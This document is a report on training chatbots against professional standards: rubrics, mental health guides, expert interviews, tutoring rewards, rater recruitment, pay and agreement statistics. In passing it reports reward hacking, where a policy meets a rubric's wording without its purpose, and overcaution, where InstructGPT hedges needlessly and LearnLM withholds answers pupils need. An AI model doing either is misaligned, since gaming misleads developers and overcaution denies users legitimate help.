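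The baseline was a model trained on a simple mark out of ten, which the same judge gave without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. A generic rubric applied to every question did worse than rubrics written for each one, because it missed what the particular question required.

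In the method that did best, the judge scored each answer against the whole rubric and gave one overall mark out of ten, instead of using the formula above. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but "brittle" and hard to tune. Developers may therefore have to choose between a reward they can inspect line by line and one that trains a slightly better model. The same judge marked answers in training and in the HealthBench test, so some of the gain may come from a better fit to how that judge marks, although the baseline models could have fitted it too.

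A smaller experiment separates the contributions more clearly. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which physicians had already written criteria, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of ten, judge sees only the answer | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
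| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by almost eight points, and turning that answer into a rubric added about four more, so much of the benefit came from giving the judge expert material in any form. Fine-tuning on expert answers scored lowest, which is consistent with the pilot by Lyu and colleagues.

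Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those written by a model, provided that the model had a reference answer to work from. This helps developers, since physicians' time is expensive, but someone still has to supply a sound reference answer, and any errors in it carry over into the rubric. For example, one medical rubric for a man with severe acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, lists recommending about 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate in the first four hours as essential, because the reference answer gives that dose. The rubric makes no allowance for a different dose, even if another clinician would defend it.

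Rubrics written by models were also poor at identifying faults. In a further test, removing the pitfalls left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it slightly, to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to generate because the writer has to anticipate how a model will fail, which often takes experience in the field. Pitfalls can also be badly worded. The acidosis rubric lists "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection" as a pitfall. The formula gives pitfalls a positive weight, so a judge that took those words literally would reward an answer for leaving the risks out.

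Rubrics also help training by giving partial credit. Pass-or-fail rewards often give every answer in a group the same score, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues calculate that if the policy succeeds 10% of the time and writes eight answers, all eight will fail on 43% of attempts. Partial credit separates answers that nearly pass from those that fail badly. In their training runs, scores varied within 44% of groups under the combined reward, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail one.

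Partial credit still cannot reward something the policy never does. Zhou and colleagues therefore show the policy some of the criteria while it writes its practice answers. Within each group, some answers get more hints than others, and the hints fade as training goes on. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way matched OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, on 500 HealthBench questions.

Researchers now use rubrics to supplement checkable rewards as well as to replace them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is right.

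A rubric leaves out anything its writer did not think to list. It also splits an answer into points that a judge can mark separately, which suits facts and recommendations better than qualities of the whole answer. For example, an answer could list every warning symptom but bury the urgent one in the middle of a long paragraph. A policy may learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose, which is a form of reward hacking.

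### Behaviour guides written with professionals

Some standards are hard to reduce to a checklist for each question. In a conversation with someone who may be suicidal or losing touch with reality, the right reply depends on what the person has said so far and on signs that may be indirect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company approached such conversations in an update to GPT-5, the default model in ChatGPT at the time. It followed five steps:

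1. Define the problem by mapping the different kinds of harm.
2. Begin to measure it, using tests, real conversations and research with users.
3. Validate the definitions and policies with outside mental health and safety experts.
4. Reduce the risks, through post-training and changes to the product.
5. Keep measuring and make further changes where needed.

The central documents are detailed guides, which OpenAI calls *taxonomies*, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and the ideal and undesired replies. They cover psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For example, when a user says they would rather talk to AI than to people, the model should be warm but encourage human contact. In OpenAI's sample reply, the chatbot says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". When a user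 believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the model should respond to the fear without confirming the belief.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part. Each did one or more of four tasks: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses clinically, rating the safety of responses from different models, and advising on the general approach. The order of the steps suggests that the company drafted the definitions and the experts then reviewed them, so it is hard to tell how much clinicians shaped what the standard covers.

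OpenAI published two sets of results on deliberately difficult conversations. In one, automated graders measured how often replies complied with the guides. In the other, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses.

| Area | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings: drop in undesired responses from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
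| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

These figures use different baselines. The automated scores compare the October model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the August version had already reduced non-ideal responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o.

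If GPT-4o had given 100 undesired responses, the August model would have given at most 75, and the October model would have given 61, based on the clinicians' 39% reduction. The update would therefore account for a drop of at most about 19%. On the automated test, non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different conversations and graders, but the gap is wide enough to doubt that clinicians would have noticed an improvement as large as the automated scores suggest.

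One likely reason is that the automated scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's own documents. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published with the update, reports further tests of the August and October versions, in which OpenAI used language models to check whether replies contained anything its policies disallowed. OpenAI also says the taxonomies help it both to teach the model and to track its performance. If a guide omits something a good clinician would do, neither the training nor the automated test will reveal the omission. The clinicians' ratings are a better check, though OpenAI recruited these clinicians and some may have helped with earlier steps.

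The gains also did not carry over fully to the next model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 gives the October model 0.944 on an automated mental health test and its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.883. On emotional reliance, the score fell from 0.986 to 0.945. Both scores remained far above the August model's, but a developer evidently can't assume that a model will still meet a standard after the next round of training.

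None of these results isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. "Post-training" could include fine-tuning on the clinicians' ideal responses as well as training on a reward, and OpenAI does not report how much each contributed. The company also estimates that non-compliant replies fell by 65% to 80% in real use. Over the same period, it expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks, so these product changes may explain part of the fall.

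A guide of this kind also covers only the model's reply. OpenAI measured whether the model's replies followed the guides, but a therapist would want to know whether a person in crisis called the hotline or felt less alone a week later.

### Drawing out tacit judgement

These documents are hard to write because experts often recognise a poor answer without being able to state the rule it breaks. A news editor may find a story slanted before working out why. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI evaluation company Forum AI, describes a method for drawing out such judgements. The method is adapted from cognitive task analysis, a set of interview techniques for studying how experienced people make decisions.

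The interviewers show senior experts an actual chatbot answer rather than asking only for general principles. They ask what the expert noticed, how the answer compares with another, and what change would alter the verdict. They then compare different experts' reasoning across many answers. After several hundred hours of interviews, Goldfarb and colleagues report that experts from different professions tended to follow a similar sequence. They first decided what kind of response the question called for, then looked at how the answer handled the question's assumptions, then checked for marks of quality specific to the field, and finally judged the answer as a whole.

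A small internal group turns the interviews into draft *editorial standards*, each with a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons. Other experts apply the draft to real answers, and the group rewrites any parts that those experts interpret differently. Once the standards are settled, specialists label a set of examples, a senior expert resolves their disagreements, and engineers adjust a judge model until it reproduces the labels. The standards stay fixed during this last stage, so the engineers cannot redefine good journalism to suit the judge.

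The method's first product is *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots handle political news. It describes standards for source quality, factual accuracy and neutrality. The experts interviewed decided that neutrality depends on the question as well as the answer, and produced a flowchart that begins by classifying the question. If a user asks for the case for a policy, a one-sided answer is neutral and refusing to write it is a failure, so a rule such as "present both sides" would get this case wrong. If the question contains a false or loaded premise, the answer should correct it without taking the other side.

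To test whether the experts were needed, Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents to build their own judges of source quality from a minimal description of the task. Forum AI's judge scored 0.79 for agreement with experts on which sources were bad, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The agents' judges scored 0.03 and 0.30. This is good evidence that a capable model does not arrive at the experts' standards on its own. It is weaker evidence for the value of the interviews, because engineers had tuned Forum AI's judge on about 230 labelled examples, while the agents had no labels and could revise only once. Even the tuned judge matched the experts only loosely on how well sourced a whole response was, with a correlation of 0.37.

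Forum AI has an interest in these results. It argues that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products and that independent experts should evaluate them instead, which is the service it offers. It also keeps the full flowcharts and test questions private, so outsiders can't examine most of the standard. It withholds the questions to stop developers from training towards them.

The company built its judges for evaluation, and using them as rewards would raise new questions. For example, NewsBench leaves answers that cite no sources out of its source-quality score, which is sensible in a test, but a developer using the score in training would have to decide what reward those answers should get. A high score on one part of the standard also doesn't guarantee a high score on another. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest source-quality score of four models, at 81.5 out of 100,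 but only 59% of its responses were free of false claims. GPT-5.5 scored 74.3 on source quality, and 91% of its responses were free of false claims. These percentages are approximate because the factuality judge tends to reject some claims that experts accept, but a reward for source quality alone would still have favoured the less accurate model.

Some of the experts' judgement is also lost, because each example ends up with a single label, and the majority decides when a panel cannot agree. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this removes ambiguity that may be meaningful, and that an equally qualified panel might have set different standards. Factual accuracy was the hardest part to standardise, largely because experts disagreed about how strictly to read, for example, a claim that "most states" hold a certain view.

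Bansal and colleagues at Vanguard used a smaller version of the same idea for training. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained each grade. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, including whether the query kept the user's intent and whether it was specific enough. Before training, they checked that a judge model using the criteria ranked held-out examples as the experts had. The reward combined the judge's score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. The trained model found the right passages up to 6% more often than models trained on pass-or-fail rewards. But the training and test questions came from a public collection of general-knowledge queries, so the result does not show that the model learned financial standards.

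### Teaching, where the standard varies

Teaching poses a different problem, because good teachers disagree about method and adapt it to the pupil. When Google set out to make its Gemini models better tutors, it consulted schools, universities and education companies. Its LearnLM Team concluded in *LearnLM* (2024) that ideal tutoring was "prohibitively difficult to define" across ages, subjects and cultures.

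The team therefore let the teacher or the developer of the teaching product set the standard by writing an instruction to the model. The instruction could be firm, such as "do not reveal the answer", or looser, such as "use a motivating tone". In the training data, each conversation began with a different instruction, and raters judged how well the model's replies followed it. RLHF on those judgements trained the model to follow teaching instructions, whatever method they described.

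The LearnLM Team found reinforcement learning "significantly more effective" than fine-tuning for this purpose, though it gives no figures for the comparison. The team says this is because judgements of whole replies capture subtle differences in how a model interprets an instruction over a long conversation.

To test LearnLM, educators played pupils in 49 scenarios, and a separate group of at least 228 educators reviewed the transcripts. On a seven-point scale, the reviewers preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by an average strength of 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. These percentages measure how strongly reviewers preferred LearnLM, not how often they preferred it. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative because the team built LearnLM from that model by adding teaching data. It measures the combined effect of the example conversations and the reinforcement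 learning.

The educators playing pupils were less impressed with LearnLM. They had no substantial preference between it and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and some found it patronising. One complained that it was "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed them. A good tutor knows when to set aside the rule against giving answers, and a reward for following instructions does little to teach that. The same reward also trains the model to follow a teacher's poor instructions.

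*PEARL* (2026), by contrast, fixes the standard in advance. It trains a tutor that teaches by asking questions, and rewards whole conversations on criteria drawn from research on learning, including being accurate, not giving away the answer, managing how much the pupil has to take in at once, adapting to the pupil and offering emotional support. This builds more knowledge of teaching into the reward, but commits the model to one view of good teaching.

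In both cases, the reward depends on what the tutor does, although the purpose of tutoring is to help the pupil learn. The LearnLM Team says it is unclear how well higher marks for teaching translate into better learning. Researchers would have to test the pupils to find out.

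## Who are the raters, and how is their work checked?

Raters apply a written standard to actual answers, and the choice of rater affects which faults training can correct. Suppose the chatbot kindly and clearly advises the man with the cold to rest and take paracetamol, but gives a daily limit that is twice the safe one.

A contractor with no medical training can tell that the answer is polite, readable and on topic, but will probably miss the error in the dose. A doctor would spot the error and notice that a warning symptom is missing, but sees only the text and can't examine the man or find out whether he understood the answer. The man knows what he meant to ask and, a week later, whether the advice helped, but he is unlikely to catch the error. A judge model can check every answer against a rubric that states the dose limit. If the rubric omits the limit, the check depends on the judge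 model's training.

Tuning a judge model on expert labels helps, but unevenly, as Forum AI found with its judge of news sources.

People with the same expertise notice different things when they use a model than when they read its transcripts. In Google's LearnLM tests, educators who read the transcripts were more impressed by the new tutor than those who had played the pupils. Contractors usually only read the answers, and they have little context. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their contractors whether each InstructGPT answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because the contractors had to speculate too much about how the answer would be used. They asked about narrower features instead, such as whether the text contained violence or gave harmful advice.

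### Lay and expert ratings of the same material

The physicians in the ClinAlign study agreed with the earlier labels, which came mostly from lay raters, only somewhat less often than they agreed with each other. This average can hide large differences on the answers that matter most. Lay and expert raters often agree when one answer is rambling or off topic, but they disagree on cases like the unnecessary antibiotics in Bangalore, where the worse treatment looks like ordinary care.

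Two recent studies of simpler tasks also found that online crowdworkers did worse than other raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used text-coding tasks from published research, in which people sort passages into categories. It gave 165 US crowdworkers 20 texts each and found that they agreed with the original human coders less than language models did.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), raters had to decide whether "they" in a passage referred to one person or several. Local students were right 80.8% of the time and did better than crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English. Self-declared expertise is therefore a poor substitute for a test. Neither study involved professional advice, so they are better evidence of how reliable crowd work is than of the value of medical or legal training.

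### How OpenAI chose its contractors

InstructGPT is still one of the best-documented cases of rater selection. Ouyang and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, and the data company Scale AI, and judged candidates on four things:

1. They flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again checked for agreement.
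3. They wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The fourth criterion was a workaround, because the company could not legally hire by demographic group but wanted a team that would recognise offence in many areas. The researchers used their own judgement to make the final choice from anonymised results.

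This procedure selected people who were alert to offensive content and tended to agree with OpenAI's researchers. None of the four criteria tested knowledge of medicine, law or any other profession. A hospital could copy the design with senior clinicians in place of the researchers, but it would then select raters who agree with those clinicians, including on any mistakes the clinicians share.

The team was also small and far from representative of users. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues kept the group small so that they could communicate closely with full-time raters, and they answered questions in a shared chat room.

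If the same people supply the training data and judge the result, a policy may score well by learning their quirks. To check for this, the InstructGPT researchers hired a second group that produced no training data. These *held-out* raters came from the same vendors but took no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group.

In another check, the researchers split the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time. Within this pool, it made little difference which raters supplied the data. But every rater in both checks came through the same recruitment channels, so the results don't show that a nurse or a lawyer would have agreed with them.

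A developer training a model to meet a professional standard needs held-out raters from that profession, ideally people who did not help write the standard. OpenAI's later mental health evaluation met only part of this requirement, because some of its clinicians may also have worked on the guides or the training.

### Written instructions

Instructions to raters can change a model's behaviour in ways their writers did not intend. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused such answers by telling raters to reward humility about uncertain knowledge. The raters may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would then have learned to favour them too.

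The instructions for the final evaluations let raters choose a much more helpful answer over a slightly more truthful or harmless one, except in high-stakes areas such as therapy, medicine and law. The rule is sensible, but to follow it in medicine, a rater must be able to tell which answer is less truthful. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to do.

Many published instructions are much vaguer. The finding that 77% of human-evaluation guidelines have at least one recurring weakness comes from Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*. They collected 3,233 papers from three language-technology conferences held between 2020 and 2022. Of the 677 that concerned human evaluation, only 202, or 29.84%, had released their guidelines. The researchers extracted 227 guidelines for text-generation tasks,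 and trained four college students to check them for eight types of weakness:

- ethical problems, such as ignoring privacy;
- wording that favours one result;
- a task definition open to several readings;
- a rating scale whose points have no definition;
- no advice on edge cases, such as ties;
- unstated assumptions about what raters already know;
- needlessly rigid or complicated instructions;
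- anything else.

The most common problems in the guidelines were unclear task definitions and undefined ratings. Under one guideline, raters had to choose the "more descriptive and/or figurative" caption for an image, using their subjective judgement. A rater who values description and one who values metaphor could both follow this guideline and still choose different captions.

The 77.09% figure covers only guidelines that researchers made public, and these were written for evaluating text-generation systems rather than for training commercial chatbots. A weakness in a guideline does not necessarily spoil the ratings, and Ruan and colleagues did not measure how much harm each one did. Some weaknesses would matter less in a professional setting. For example, a guideline for cardiologists can reasonably assume that its readers know cardiology. But unclear definitions are a particular danger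 in expert work, because experienced practitioners will fill the gap with their own habits instead of asking what the developer meant.

### Practice items, hidden tests and second opinions

Ruan and colleagues used several routine checks on their own four students. The students trained on the task, then had to pass a test of ten guidelines before starting. The researchers reviewed each day's work and made a student redo any batch that was less than 80% accurate. Two students judged each guideline, and a third decided when they disagreed.

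Developers can also mix in items with known answers, without telling raters which ones they are. Someone clicking at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four two-way questions right, so a few such items catch most people who are not reading. Choosing these items is difficult. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labels for interview quotations, took its four test questions from examples on which earlier raters had agreed strongly. One paired the label "Family & Friends" with a quotation from someone who had encouraged their sons and daughter to vaccinate the grandchildren.

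Items this clear test whether a rater is paying attention and understands the labels, but not whether the rater handles hard cases well, which is where a professional standard matters. A medical project would also need some items that lay readers tend to get wrong but clinicians agree on, such as the example of antibiotics for a cold.

Having several raters label the same item corrects for carelessness but makes shared misconceptions worse. If three raters each judge correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, because most of them believe that antibiotics cure colds, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Repeated labels also multiply the cost, which is why most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor.

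An adjudicator, such as the senior expert at Forum AI, can overrule a mistaken majority but sees only the cases that someone refers. If three junior raters agree on the wrong answer, they have no disagreement to refer, so projects also need to send the adjudicator a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

### Pay, deadlines and work outside a rater's field

All these checks depend on raters having time to do the job properly. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of Google workers and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, citing Bloomberg, reports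 that some raters of Google's Bard chatbot had earlier earned as little as $14 an hour while working very fast.

Some employers set an estimated time for each task. More than half of the surveyed workers who had such estimates felt they were often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The figures are self-reported and the union campaigns on these issues, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the problems are across the industry.

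A rater comparing two long medical answers can take in their tone and layout at a glance, but checking a drug dose takes several minutes. Under a tight time limit, the rater will probably judge what is quick to judge, though the survey did not measure this, and the reward model will learn from those judgements. As a precaution, the interview-quotation study kept pay at $12 an hour by raising payments whenever the work took longer than estimated.

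Unlike OpenAI, Google moved towards having raters judge work outside their field. Its guidelines had allowed raters at the outsourcing company GlobalLogic to skip prompts for which they lacked "crucial expertise". In late 2024, GlobalLogic told them to stop doing so, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, which draws on a TechCrunch report. A contractor with no scientific background would then have to rate an answer to a specialised cardiology question.

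Android Authority reported that Google defended collecting these ratings by pointing to the many factors its raters' feedback covers. A layperson can judge whether an explanation of heart disease is readable, and that judgement is useful if the developer stores it separately from a judgement of accuracy. If the rater gives a single overall preference, the reward model's training data doesn't show that the preference reflects only style.

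### Shortcuts and borrowed answers

Careless work can be very common when vetting is weak. In the pronoun study, the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers for inattention and poor quality, but they still had to pay everyone. This raised the price per 100 labels from a nominal $40.98 to $93.33 for usable ones, more than the $68.75 they paid the students. This is one study of one task, and a well-screened pool should do better, but it shows that the advertised price of labels can be far below the price of usable ones.

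The 56% also does not measure how many workers had asked a chatbot. If a rater pastes a chatbot's answer into a demonstration, the policy learns to imitate another chatbot, including its errors. If a rater uses a chatbot to compare answers, the developer pays for human judgement but gets a model's preference, which may favour text like its own.

Checks based on agreement are poorly suited to catching raters who use chatbots, because two raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the agreement between language models and human coders closely tracked the agreement among the coders. A crowdworker who handed those tasks to a chatbot would probably have looked more reliable than one who did them honestly. Using a chatbot may be harmless or even an improvement for simple coding, but it defeats the purpose when the work is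 judged by a professional standard, because the developer has hired people to supply judgement that models lack.

Some companies monitor their raters' screens instead. Mercor, a large supplier of expert raters, had one writer agree to install monitoring software before starting work. Such software does not record a chatbot open on the rater's phone. A slower method is to ask raters to explain their choices and have a specialist discuss a sample of the explanations with them, which tests whether they understand their verdicts.

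### The market for expert judgement

Demand for professional raters grew because chatbots trained on contractors' preferences learned to sound intelligent but were still unreliable. They improved faster at programming because software could test their code, and AI companies set out to create comparable tests for other work by paying professionals to write detailed criteria. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) listed Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the firms recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors by November 2025, some of them for hundreds of dollars an hour.

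Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. It switched to supplying professionals who produce training data after AI developers asked for them. By 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion, and it says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Mercor screens recruits through video interviews conducted by an AI system and has them sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). One contractor told the columnist that the pay was excellent.

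Pay varies widely between companies. *The AI Training Rate Card*, an analysis of advertised rates by the job board AITraining.jobs, found that on 4 December 2026 the median offer for US roles in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The ClinAlign research team's spending on physicians' time also works out at about $24 an hour.

Advertised rates also overstate what people earn when work comes and goes. Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of raters for a 2026 feature in The Verge. In recommending the feature, Longreads describes the work as low-paid and precarious, and quotes a screenwriter who calls it "the gig economy to the very extreme". Earning decent money depends partly on luck and on meeting each platform's productivity metrics.

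凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), apparently a Chinese translation of the feature, follows a content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. She joined several hundred people writing example questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for a client whose name the managers withheld. Nobody told her what the project was for, which a professional would normally want to know before deciding what makes an answer suitable. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

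She was next offered work rating conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. The induction was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She had already lost one job without warning, so she worked until she could no longer stay awake. Raters in that position have good reason to hurry and little reason to report unclear criteria.

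Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the raters as a mixture of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs earning extra money, and new graduates with advanced degrees. Because raters are not necessarily established practitioners, a developer buying "expert" labels needs to know what degrees they hold, what specialty they practised in, and how recently.

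Because experts are expensive, developers also try to choose what the experts work on. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes Thomson Reuters' model for legal, tax and journalistic work. Its developers steered experts' data collection towards topics that the existing training data covered thinly. They put the total cost of development at about $40 million, including staff, computing, vendors and the experts' pay.

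### Distressing material

Some raters read disturbing material. In spring 2025, xAI asked employees on its human data team to sign a waiver warning of "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content", according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, Washington Post). The Independent reported that the waiver also mentioned possible "psychological stress".

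Business Insider separately reported that some xAI workers had encountered AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy* recounts that 12 of the more than 30 current and former workers Business Insider interviewed said they had dealt with sexually explicit content, including requests for such material. People who agree to talk to reporters are not a representative sample, so these numbers cannot show how common the experience is across the company. Raters can also have little support. In the union survey, only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

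Developers cannot always keep raters away from distressing material. Clinicians have to read and judge conversations about suicide, for example, to train a chatbot to respond well to someone who is suicidal. DeepMind protected its raters by collecting less data on some of Sparrow's rules, which may be one reason training did not improve Sparrow's performance on them.

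## How far do raters agree?

Two conscientious raters with the same instructions often judge the same answer differently. Inter-rater agreement measures how often, or how closely, their judgements match. Researchers report it in several ways, and a figure that sounds high on one measure can be poor on another.

### Four measures

The simplest measure of agreement is *percentage agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Researchers usually report it for preference comparisons. It includes cases where raters agree by luck. Two people who toss coins to choose the better of two answers will agree half the time.

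Luck plays a larger part when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two clinicians check 200 chatbot answers. Each accepts 160 of them, or 80%, and they give the same verdict on 150, or 75%. If each had accepted 80% at random, both would have accepted 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both would have rejected 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on 68% anyway. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

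kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The low figure reflects a real disagreement about which answers to reject. The clinicians agreed on accepting 135 answers and rejecting 15, but each accepted 25 of the 40 answers that the other rejected. If a developer asked each of them for a list of unsafe answers, the two lists of 40 would have only 15 answers in common. If each clinician had accepted only half the answers, the same 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.50.

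Kappa suits two raters who sort items into categories. When the categories have an order, *weighted kappa* gives partial credit when raters choose nearby categories. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists graded the suicide risk in 20 posts on a four-level scale, and each pair had a weighted kappa of about 0.94 or higher. The weighting penalised small differences lightly, counting a one-level gap only a ninth as much as a three-level gap, and no two psychiatrists differed by more than one level on any post.

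*Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of raters, copes with missing ratings, and has versions for categories, ranks and numbers. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used alpha to measure how far clinicians agreed in their ratings of chatbot safety, because alpha suits several raters who use some categories more than others. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 is good and 0.67 is the minimum acceptable.

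Alpha also counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, because it estimates chance agreement from all the raters' scores pooled. If one rater gives every answer 4 out of 5 and another gives every answer 2, kappa is 0 but alpha is close to −1. Alpha is this low because the raters never give the same answer the same score, while two scores drawn at random from the pool would match about half the time. A negative alpha therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one rater likes what the other dislikes.

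For numerical scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. ICC(2,1) estimates the reliability of a single rater's score, and ICC(2,k) that of the average score of k raters. A common guide treats values below 0.40 as poor, 0.40 to 0.59 as fair, 0.60 to 0.74 as good and anything higher as excellent. The ICC falls when all the answers are of similar quality, because there is little real difference between them.

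### Agreement on which answer is better

In the 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, raters chose the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. According to the paper's main text, the authors and raters agreed 38% of the time on cheerful story continuations and 46% on summaries. The appendix instead gives those figures for pairs of raters, and says an author and a rater agreed 44% of the time on continuations and 38% on summaries. All of these rates are well below the authors' agreement with each other, which was about 60%.

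Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to pick the better of two summaries, which raises chance agreement to 50%. Their raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. On a subset that the researchers also judged, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73%. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the contractors who supplied training data and 77.3% among the held-out raters.

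Applying the kappa formula, with chance set at 25% or 50% and no allowance for ties, puts these figures on a rough common scale:

| Who agreed with whom | Task | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: author and rater (appendix) | Best of four summaries | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: two raters (appendix) | Best of four summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: two authors | Best of four summaries | 61% | 0.48 |
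| Stiennon and colleagues: two researchers | Better of two summaries | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researcher and rater | Better of two summaries | 77% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: two training raters | Ranking answers to instructions | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: two held-out raters | Ranking answers to instructions | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| ClinAlign study: two physicians | Better of two health answers | 70% | 0.40 |

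The authors' 61% agreement on four-way choices is about as good as the researchers' 73% on two-way choices. The physicians in the ClinAlign study agreed slightly less than general-purpose contractors did. Expertise therefore did not bring closer agreement, although health answers may be harder to compare.

Differences of a few percentage points between studies mean little, because agreement depends heavily on which answers the raters compare. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most proficient raters on the easiest pairs. In the hardest pairs, both summaries came from the same trained policy, so they were often similar. InstructGPT's held-out raters, who were not screened, agreed with each other more than the screened raters did, but they may have had easier answers to rank.

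### Agreement on whether an answer is acceptable

OpenAI reports that its mental health clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. These rates are similar to those for summaries, but the clinicians judged single responses, so the agreement expected by chance depends on how many responses they found desirable. If they found half desirable, kappa is 0.42 to 0.54. If they found 80% desirable, as in the example of the two clinicians, kappa is 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but gives no figure corrected for chance.

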